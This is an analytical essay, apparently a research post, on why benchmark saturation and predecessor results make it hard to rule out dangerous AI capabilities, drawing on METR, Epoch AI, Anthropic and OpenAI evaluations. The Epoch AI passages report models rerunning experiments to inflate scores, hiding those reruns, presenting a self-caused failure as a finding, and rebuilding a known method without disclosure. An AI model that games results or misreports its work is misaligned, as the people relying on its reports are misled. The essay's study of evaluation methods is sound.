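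An unrecognised ceiling like this is dangerous when a benchmark is used to rule out a capability. If a developer set the pass mark on ExploitGym at 70%, no model would reach it, however capable, and the developer would keep concluding that its models lacked the capability. A pass mark makes sense only if someone has confirmed that enough of the tasks can be solved to reach it.

Faulty scoring can have the same effect. OpenAI released the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often fail on it have tests that reject working solutions. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected how much a model had trained on the code collections behind the benchmark. Levelled-off scores on it may therefore be weak evidence that models have stopped improving at programming.

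### The record so far

Epoch AI considers Cybench and CyberGym essentially saturated. CyberGym gives models descriptions of 1,507 past software flaws and asks them to make the software crash. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. Anthropic found that the best models cause some crash at least 95% of the time, and the remaining failures are often crashes from the wrong flaw, which the instructions don't clearly forbid. Together with METR's suites, these benchmarks give a rough idea of how long agent benchmarks have lasted:

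| Benchmark | Release | Sign of saturation | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | August 2024 | Mythos Preview essentially fills it, April 2026 | 20 months |
| METR suite 1.0 | March 2025 | METR replaces it with a longer suite, January 2026 | 10 months |
| CyberGym | June 2025 | Mythos Preview essentially fills it, April 2026 | 10 months |
| METR suite 1.1 | 29 January 2026 | Cotra calls it nearly saturated, 5 March 2026 | 5 weeks |
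| METR suite 1.1 | 29 January 2026 | METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, 8 May 2026 | 14 weeks |
| METR suite 2 | 20 November 2026 | None yet | |

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February also describes version 1.1 as "now nearly saturated" and says that METR would have to design even longer tasks.

The harder cyber benchmarks that showed the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 may not last longer. Epoch AI listed one of them, ExploitBench, as unsaturated on 11 June 2026, but by 1 September OpenAI had reported a perfect score on it for Astra. OpenAI worried, however, that the model might have seen some of the vulnerabilities in training.

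These times aren't strictly comparable. Cybench saturated when a model solved nearly all of its tasks, while METR's suite stopped giving reliable readings for the best models when it still contained tasks that no model could do. Version 1.1 was also older than its release date suggests, because METR had taken the added tasks from an existing collection.

### Doubling times and the life of a suite

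How long a suite of timed tasks lasts depends on how quickly models' horizons grow. METR has published several estimates of the doubling time, and they differ according to the suite and the starting year:

| Suite and models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 1.0, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 1.0, since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
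| 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Part of the difference between suites comes from the choice of tasks, and METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on version 1.1. But on both suites, growth is faster when measured from a later starting year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, though it says this could be an artefact of the tasks METR chose. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news outlet The Information for a doubling time of about 3.6 months on version 2, which is also about tenfold growth a year.

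These trends may not hold for very long tasks. They start with models whose horizons were a few minutes, and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from two to 30 minutes, so some of the early doublings were unusually easy. Progress has shown little sign of slowing since then. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and its estimated horizon was more than twice as long, though the uncertainty intervals are too wide to calculate a doubling time from two models.

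If the best model has a horizon of *h* hours, a suite is reliable up to *L* hours and horizons double every *d* days, the suite will last about

d × log₂(L/h) days.

For version 1.1, *L* was 16 hours and Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, which leaves about 1.6 doublings. That comes to 209 days with a doubling time of 131 days, or 142 days with one of 89. METR posted its warning 140 days after adding Opus 4.5 to its chart. The close match is partly luck, since models reach the chart some time after their release, but METR could have used the formula in January to predict that version 1.1 would stay useful for months rather than years.

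By the same formula, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, raising *L* tenfold makes a suite last about a year longer. The expert hours needed to time people on each task would also rise tenfold. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the same increase would have added almost two years.

A developer with a fixed threshold needs a suite to stay reliable only until models reach that threshold, because after that the right conclusion is that the model has the capability. Version 1.1 stopped being reliable at 16 hours, which is too low for a 40-hour threshold. Going from 16 hours to 40 takes about 1.3 doublings, or four to six months at recent rates. During those months, a model could be below the threshold, but the suite couldn't show it.

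The actual gap was slightly longer, with version 2 appearing 28 weeks after METR's warning. By then, Faisal reports, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. On work that a computer can check, the best models seem to have gone from the limit of the old suite to roughly the 40-hour threshold before METR published a suite that could measure them.

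Version 2 still contains work that models fail. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Those failures could support ruling out a threshold that requires research judgement, but not one that requires only a week of well-specified programming.

Some models released between the two suites had no published horizon for months. In August 2026, METR's chart still had none for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says it sometimes skips releases because its capacity is limited.

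## What a predecessor's results say about its successor

When a new model's horizon hasn't been measured, or the model fails too few tasks in a suite to bound its horizon, the best evidence about the model is often the record of an earlier one from the same developer. That record is much stronger evidence of what the new model can do than of what it can't.

### Successes carry over and failures expire

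If a predecessor completed a task, its successor very probably can too, because a developer's new top model seldom loses abilities that the old one had. If the predecessor failed, the successor may have since gained the ability. To draw a conclusion about the successor, we need a further premise that limits how much ability the developer added in between. This is the continuity premise, and the argument that uses it looks like this:

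1. The predecessor's time horizon is at most 12 hours.
2. The successor's horizon is at most twice as long.
3. So the successor's horizon is at most 24 hours.

Tests of the predecessor support the first premise. The second depends on how the developer trained the new model, which outsiders usually don't know.

A new model can succeed at a task that its predecessor usually failed only months earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, but in several hundred attempts it turned them into working attacks only twice. Anthropic then turned this task into a formal test, using Firefox's JavaScript engine without some of the browser's defences. In that test, Mythos Preview, announced two months after Opus 4.6, built working attacks very reliably.

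A model's near miss can warn that a successor may soon succeed. A full attack on one of AISI's simulated corporate networks takes 32 steps. No model had completed them all until an early version of Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. But Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps in its best attempt, according to *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post that analyses public test results. An evaluator who counted only complete attacks would have seen a sudden jump from zero.

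A successor can score lower than its predecessor on individual tests. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, Opus 4.5 achieved a 252-fold speedup on the kernel task, while Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold. Opus 4.5 also passed slightly more of the hard tests on the compiler task (69% against 66%). Luck and elicitation probably explain most of these gaps, since Opus 4.6 reached a 427-fold kernel speedup with another scaffold. When trying to rule out a capability, it is safer to assume the successor can match the predecessor's score wherever the predecessor did better.

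### How much margin a rule-out needs

Suppose horizons double every *d* months and the successor arrives *g* months after the predecessor. If the predecessor's upper bound is *U*, the successor's is about U × 2^(g/d). To rule out a threshold of *T* hours, this has to be less than *T*, so

U < T × 2^(−g/d).

Take the 40-hour threshold, a three-month gap and a doubling time of 4.3 months, which is METR's 131-day estimate. Three months is then 0.7 doublings, so horizons grow by a factor of 1.62, and the predecessor's upper bound has to be below about 25 hours. Other estimates of the doubling time give somewhat different limits:

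| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Predecessor's upper bound must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 months | 1.38-fold | 29 hours |
| 4.3 months | 1.62-fold | 25 hours |
| 3.6 months | 1.78-fold | 22 hours |
| 2.9 months | 2.03-fold | 20 hours |

The choice of doubling time makes only a moderate difference over three months. Over a year, the limit would be 11 hours at the slowest rate and about two hours at the fastest, so a year-old result is useful only if the predecessor was very far below the threshold.

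Even if Opus 4.5's time horizon is 12.2 hours, the upper end of its interval, a successor released three months later should still fall short of 40 hours. Growing from 12.2 to 40 hours would take about seven months if horizons doubled every 4.3 months, or five months if they doubled every 2.9 months.

The gap may also be longer than the time between release dates, because a developer may use a model internally before releasing it. When METR projected the abilities of OpenAI's future models from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it assumed that OpenAI could have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. Adding two months to the three-month gap in our example lowers the limit from 25 hours to about 18.

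### Trying the method on real models

We can check the method by using the 131-day doubling time to project each leading model's horizon from its predecessor's. The measured horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from METR's version 1.1 release, and that of Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra.

| Earlier model | Later model | Gap | Projected horizon | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2.0 hours) | GPT-5 | 3.7 months | 3.7 hours | 3.6 hours |
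| GPT-5 (3.6 hours) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.6 months | 6.4 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (5.3 hours) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 months | 8 hours | 12 hours |

The first two matches are less impressive than they look, because METR used these same models to estimate the doubling time. Opus 4.6 is a fairer test, since it came out after METR had published the estimate. Its measured horizon was half as long again as the projection. (With the older doubling time of 6.4 months, the projection would have been about seven hours.)

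This doesn't show that the trend broke. The interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, includes eight hours, and its estimate falls to about seven hours without METR's public tasks.

The upper bounds disagree much more. Opus 4.5's upper end of 12.2 hours projects to about 18 hours for Opus 4.6, which would rule out a 40-hour horizon. METR's direct test of Opus 4.6 had an upper end of 66 hours, which would not. Because METR's suite had enough hard tasks to bound Opus 4.5's horizon but not Opus 4.6's, a developer could reasonably argue that the predecessor's results are the better evidence if it has good independent grounds for the continuity premise. But we would normally check that premise by testing the successor directly, and here the direct test was too weak to do so.

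METR made a more careful projection in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It resampled its data to get a range of plausible horizons for the model and plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models, extrapolated each combination, and took the 97.5th percentile. This gave an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR thought most similar methods would give less than 20 hours, still too low for the risks it was assessing.

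METR acknowledged that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months and had assumed no major breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. The projection also depended on the first version of METR's suite. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% on version 1.1, and the same increase would raise 13 hours 25 minutes to about 21 hours.

The first suite could hardly have confirmed that a model had reached the bound either. METR calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on each task, and got only about ten hours. METR considered even this estimate biased upwards, because the calculation used whichever agent had been luckiest on each task.

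### What can support the continuity premise

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the thresholds for stronger safeguards. But he considered the evidence in its system card weak and said he would have been much less sure based on the card alone. He relied heavily on continuity with earlier models, including an assumption that Opus 4.5 wasn't a big scale-up. He also used other evidence, such as METR's time horizons.

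One reply questioned that assumption, suggesting that Opus 4.5 might have had much more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers than Opus 4 or 4.1. Anthropic had cut the model's price, which hinted at newer hardware that would also have made this kind of training practical for a large model. This was speculative, but METR's results fit it. On the first suite, the horizon rose from 114 minutes for Opus 4.1 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, a 2.5-fold increase in less than four months. The intervals are wide, but an outsider who assumed a small update would probably have underestimated the change.

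Even with the same training compute, a later model would probably be more capable because training methods improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, although their estimates ranged from no reduction to fiftyfold. By their central estimate, a developer that never increased its training compute would still improve its models about half as fast as the best models improve. Under their conversion to time horizons, the developer's models would have time horizons that grew roughly threefold a year, or 1.3-fold in three months. A promise that the successor used no more compute than its predecessor would therefore reduce the margin needed but not remove it.

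The developer knows more than outsiders about what changed between models. Besides giving the assurances on METR's checklist, OpenAI shared confidential information about the assumptions behind METR's 20-hour limit for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This is the right kind of evidence for assuming continuity between models, but readers of METR's report can't assess it.

The other main support is a long, stable trend. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian point out that the method for estimating horizons doesn't use models' release dates, so the exponential growth isn't built into the method. That makes the trend more convincing, but it doesn't explain why the growth should continue. Horizons could also jump if difficulty levels off beyond the suite's longest tasks, as it does between two and 30 minutes of human time.

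### How well people have predicted the next models

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. At the time, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, by Opus 4.5. By 5 March she considered the forecast much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours with ten months of the year left. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure a horizon that long.

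Choosing a growth rate was much of the difficulty. Projecting 13 months ahead from Opus 4.5 gives a time horizon of about 22 hours with METR's 196-day doubling time, 43 hours with 131 days and 116 hours with 89 days. Cotra had started from the slow long-run trend and added a little in case growth had sped up. By November, according to Faisal's account of METR's new suite, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is near the top of Cotra's January range and well short of 100 hours, though results from the two suites aren't strictly comparable.

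Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six ways of predicting benchmark scores. For agents, they chose a method that uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and then uses that rating to predict its benchmark score. When they tried this method on question-and-answer benchmarks, using only earlier models to predict later ones, its typical error for the best models was about 9.5 percentage points. A forecast of 40% for the next model would therefore be weak evidence that it will score below a pass mark of 50%. Some of these trials covered only two months, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of longer forecasts.

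The team's best guess was that a well-elicited agent would reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. In April 2026, the first month of that interval, Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, in each of ten attempts. The team had warned that its approach might be too conservative because it didn't account for models that reason at length before answering.

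Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was much closer. They expected 90% around March 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April. However, *How good is Mythos?* calculates from OpenAI's audit that at least 16% of the benchmark's problems are faulty. A score above about 84% therefore probably includes some memorised answers or luck, and may not be a good measure of ability.

Forecasts of a successor's performance usually improve if they include its scores on at least a few simple benchmarks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) describes accurate predictions of how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do as agents. The researchers used agent results only from much weaker models, but also the two models' own scores on simpler benchmarks.

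*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) predicts success on individual programming tasks by adding the language model's ability to the scaffold's and subtracting the task's difficulty. This method can predict results for a new combination of a known model and a known scaffold, but not for a language model that has no results. A developer trying to rule out a capability can therefore use past results to partly replace tests of a new combination, but still has to run a new model on at least some tasks.

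### Comparing models on a common scale

A quick comparison works only if the two models share a test that is neither too easy nor too hard for them. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and so would many better models. Several recent models would get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by statistically combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into a single scale.

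Ho and colleagues developed the method. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

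Suppose an old model has taken only benchmark X, where it scored 27%, and a new model has taken only benchmark Y, where it scored 73%. A third model has taken both and scored 82% on X and 18% on Y. If both slopes are 1, the third model is 1.5 units above the difficulty of X and 1.5 units below that of Y, so Y is three units harder than X. The old model is one unit below X and the new one is one unit above Y, so the new model is five units more capable than the old one, even though they have no test in common.

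*Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the public index uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index's ranking of models doesn't seem to depend much on Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks. *Messier* (2026) ranked 74 models using a separate collection of agent results, and the result had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI.

The method can't make up for a lack of hard benchmarks. In the formula, with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 units, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.7. One faulty question can therefore change a model's estimate a lot if all its scores are near the top.

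A single number also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A successor could score only slightly higher on the ECI but be much better at hacking. The ECI can therefore show that a successor is unexpectedly strong overall, but a score in the expected range doesn't rule out a jump in one dangerous skill.

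### The jump to Mythos Preview

Anthropic used its own version of the index in the system card for Mythos Preview. It combined Epoch AI's public data with its internal results, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. It plotted the scores of its own best models over time, fitted one line to the scores before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

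The calculation was meant to help rule out that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's research. If overall capabilities aren't improving faster than before, AI can't be making them improve faster. But the calculation showed that capabilities were improving faster, so it couldn't rule out a large speed-up from AI.

The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the breakpoint. With the break at Opus 4.5, progress rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. In the second case, the later line depends on just two models released about two months apart, so a small error in either score would change its slope a lot.

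Mythos Preview's score is uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, using a random 80% of the benchmarks each time, and the error bars for Mythos Preview were large. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. Ho and colleagues had also found that this kind of test for acceleration often gives false positives. On simulated data with no acceleration, their version reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

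*How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of the earlier trend on Anthropic's index. On an estimate of the public ECI, the lead is only about one month, with a range from one month behind to almost four months ahead. Adding some other benchmarks raises that estimate to two months. One reason for the difference is that the public trend includes other developers' models. A developer that had fallen behind its competitors could jump well above its own trend just by catching up.

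The same post found Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of the trend in hacking. Its strongest evidence was CyberGym, which the post considered unsaturated but Epoch AI later judged essentially saturated. A nearly saturated test makes the successor's gain look small, which is a serious risk when evaluators rely on tests taken by both models to argue for continuity between them.

For judging a successor, the developer's own trend matters more than the industry's, because the known upper bound is for that developer's earlier model. If Mythos Preview was five to seven months ahead of Anthropic's trend and came two months after Opus 4.6, Anthropic made seven to nine months of normal progress in two months. If horizons grew in step with the index and normally double every 4.3 months, ruling out a 40-hour horizon for Mythos Preview would have required an upper bound for Opus 4.6 below 9 to 13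 hours. The margin formula would have given 29 hours.

Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains came from human research, without much help from AI. That matters for a threshold about AI speeding up research, but not for the continuity premise, because a predecessor's failures stop being good evidence about its successor just as quickly after a human breakthrough as after one made by AI.

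Mythos Preview may have been an exception. It was 5.8 points above the earlier trend line on Anthropic's index, while Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only about one point above it. But nobody could have known from Opus 4.6's results which of these two margins to expect from the next model.

### When a new model needs a new assessment

Anthropic's earlier policies required it to determine whether each model needed the safeguards attached to a threshold. Version 3, from February 2026, instead requires Anthropic to publish regular Risk Reports covering all its models. If it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview met this condition.

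The wording gives Anthropic more flexibility, but it is hard to apply without testing the model first, and the usual tests may be saturated. A developer could see scores of 97% and 98% and wrongly conclude that the second model isn't significantly more capable. A fixed schedule, or a limit on how much more training a model can have before its next assessment, would avoid that problem. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered only six months of further development at the usual pace.

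OpenAI treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High in biology and deployed it with the safeguards it used for GPT-5. It separately found that the model did not reach High in AI self-improvement. This follows the asymmetry between successes and failures, since a developer can safely assume that a successor keeps a dangerous ability but needs new evidence to say that it still lacks one.

Under Google's framework, a negative finding about one model also permits further development. That development may produce a more capable model, so the timing of the next assessment matters.

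### What months of public use can add

Public use can help show that evaluators didn't underestimate the predecessor. Users try far more tasks, prompts and scaffolds than any test team. If many of them spend months trying to give a model week-long projects and it keeps getting stuck, its failures in tests are less likely to be due to poor elicitation.

METR used this kind of evidence for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Earlier agents could do many hour-long programming tasks in METR's suite but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR had also found that AI tools in early 2025 gave experienced open-source developers little or no productivity benefit. It therefore treated its benchmark results as a rough upper bound on what agents could do in practice.

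A predecessor's public use is weaker evidence about misuse. The public version of a model has safeguards, so an absence of attacks might only mean that the safeguards worked. Attackers also have good reason to hide their successes. If someone stole the next model or removed its safeguards, the predecessor's clean public record would be little reassurance.

Learning what a model can do by using it also takes time. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the system card appeared. In the first few weeks, some reported that it had made major research contributions on its own, but Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were smaller than they had seemed or different in kind.

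Meanwhile, the next model's release gets closer. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, horizons grow by about 17% during each extra month spent observing the predecessor. Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5 as Anthropic's most capable model after only two and a half months.

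## What a near-perfect score does not show

If a new model completes nearly every task in a suite, its developer can no longer use that suite to show that the model lacks a capability. The score doesn't show that the model has the capability either, because evaluators pick proxy tasks that anyone with the capability could do, and many agents without it may be able to do them too.

Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) shows how natural it is to draw a broad conclusion from a near-perfect score. It considers SWE-bench effectively saturated by Mythos Preview's 93.9%, describes the benchmark as a reliable proxy for general coding ability, and concludes that AI can automate a major component of AI research. That conclusion is fairly modest and has other support, since most people the author meets at the leading companies now code entirely through AI. The score alone would show only that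 the model can repair faults in existing programs when tests can confirm the repair.

### Why models master tidy tasks first

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found signs that progress had sped up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have explicitly targeted both fields, and answers in both are easy to verify. Evaluators also like checkable tasks because they can score them automatically. Benchmark scores therefore tend to rise faster than ability at work that is harder to check.

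A check also helps the agent during the test. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. Ten attempts raise its chance to 89% if it can tell when it has succeeded, but if it has to submit one of the ten at random, its chance is still 20%. An agent rebuilding a program can compare its copy with the original any number of times, but an agent writing a research proposal has no such check.

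The person who writes a well-defined task has done part of the work by choosing the goal and deciding what counts as reaching it. In open-ended research, the agent has to choose the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle the question, and notice when an approach has failed.

When a person has a difficult skill, we can often infer that they have easier ones. Someone who can make a program 30 times faster can probably also follow a page limit. This inference is much less safe for AI models. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "jagged", meaning that they reach expert level on many challenging tasks and fail at others that most people find simple.

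### Work that people have to judge

The judgement-heavy tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added to METR's suite in November 2026 test this gap directly. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

But the evaluation designs are improving. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is consistent with the finding that no design was useful, if a design can be competent without being one that METR's researchers would want to run. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

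In October, Epoch AI ran a broader test based on its own staff's work, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

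The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. The mistake made the results worthless, but an automatic check that the experiment ran and produced a results table would have missed it.

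A score of 65% also doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because the requirements they meet may be the easier ones. Even 95% might not be enough. If a piece of work has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time, so somebody has to check and correct most of what it produces.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November test of those two models and four others on Epoch AI's work. None met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on the ECI. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index, eight points above Fable 5.1. A model can therefore lead on an index built from many benchmarks and still produce work that an employer would send back.

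### Research from start to finish

Tasks that can be scored automatically aren't always easy for AI. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, an agent has to invent a training method for language models, and its score is how much the method improves a model's performance. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compare the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

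On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the method's much slower training and excluding gains from outside the task's rules. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance. Even if a method has no effect, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The models' reasoning showed that they knew rerunning would inflate their results. Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

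The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but both still fell short of the original result. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to implement the method after several bad results. So a shortage of ideas can't be the whole explanation. Each experiment is expensive and its result is noisy, so these checks are much less useful to an agent than a test that runs in seconds and always gives the same answer.

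Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also removed the fixed metric. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked an agent to write a paper answering each one. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional GPU credits and full web access. The original authors, who knew the questions extremely well, then graded the results as conference reviewers would. Because their papers were unpublished, the agent couldn't have found the original authors' answers online.

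The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions similar to the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They also asked AI reviewers for feedback and mostly responded by adding caveats, but never got an acceptance in dozens of rounds. Both papers broke the conference's length limit.

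Neither agent spent half of its budget for model usage, so poor elicitation may explain part of the failure. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Nearly all the same problems recurred, so the first scaffold probably wasn't the main cause. A scaffold that forced agents to keep exploring might still do better.

### Measurements inside OpenAI and Google

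Developers can also look at how agents perform on the work their own researchers give them. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI groups these tasks by the estimated time a human would need and uses an AI classifier to judge whether the agent succeeded. The published success rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

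OpenAI published a second post in November, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). The last figure illustrates that programming inside a company can be much harder for agents than programming in a benchmark.

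For comparison, METR's fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 predicts success on about 70% of METR's tasks of around three hours. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so OpenAI's agents in late 2026 apparently did worse on OpenAI researchers' tasks than an older model did on METR's.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between benchmark-based and internal time horizons is enormous. Naam uses 80% time horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed four times out of five. The benchmark-based horizon for the best model in September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. When Naam compares benchmark-based and internal horizons for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

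These ratios compare different quantities. Naam's benchmark horizons are extrapolated from ECI scores, not measured on METR's tasks, and 80% horizons depend heavily on the choice of curve. The human times also differ, because METR's testers lack the background that made maintainers five to 18 times as fast as contractors. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, the same task is much shorter on OpenAI's scale.

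Researchers also sometimes make requests that are impossible or too vague, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose 15% of requests fail for these reasons, whatever their length. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the agent then has to succeed at 94% of the rest. With a slope like Opus 4.6's, this shortens the 80% horizon about tenfold.

| Difference between the two measures | Possible effect on the gap |
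|---|---|
| METR's testers lack background that a company's researchers have | Makes it 5 to 18 times too large |
| 15% of internal requests are impossible or too vague | Makes it about 10 times too large |
| METR's 80% horizons are too long, as Moss argues | Makes it about 10 times too large |
| Some internal successes needed human help | Makes it too small |

Any two of the first three effects could together account for a 33-fold gap. The systematic error in human times that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, would explain only a small part of it.

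A comparison at 50% is less sensitive to impossible requests and to the choice of curve. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks unaided, so their internal 50% horizon is probably about two or three hours. On METR's newest suite, the best models reach about a working week, which is 13 to 20 times as long. Testers' lack of background could explain most of this gap. But some of it is probably real, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, which OpenAI considers easier and more verifiable.

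Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. A fixed difference in how the two measure human time can't explain the slower growth, but a change in the work could, because OpenAI's researchers have been delegating more high-level tasks. If three-hour tasks in October were harder to specify than three-hour tasks in June, agents could have improved a lot without a matching rise in the measured horizon.

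Google's safety report for its latest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a time horizon. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is taking over some parts of the work with people still involved.

### How much reassurance the failures offer

A developer could use these failures to argue anew that models lack the capability, but that argument would have to meet the same conditions as the old one, and the samples are small. By the formula for a run of failures, an agent that fails two independent research questions could still have a true success rate of up to 78%. For 11 failures on Epoch AI's tasks, the bound is 24%. But Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. Counting that task as a success would raise the bound to about 34%.

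Some of the tasks are also too hard to serve as proxies for the 40-hour threshold. Researchers had worked for months on the questions in the two NeurIPS submissions, and few experts could write a publishable paper in a week. An agent could therefore fail Kirgis and colleagues' test and still meet the threshold. Epoch AI's staff tasks are a better match for a threshold about replacing a junior employee, because its employees regularly do them.

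The gap may not last long either. When an Epoch AI researcher tried to automate his own tasks in February, AI failed all of them. By October, the best models met about two-thirds of the requirements on a larger set, and Epoch AI had partly automated its chart-making. The two sets of tasks differ, so these results don't measure a trend, but they are a reason not to treat an old failure as evidence that a new model lacks the capability.

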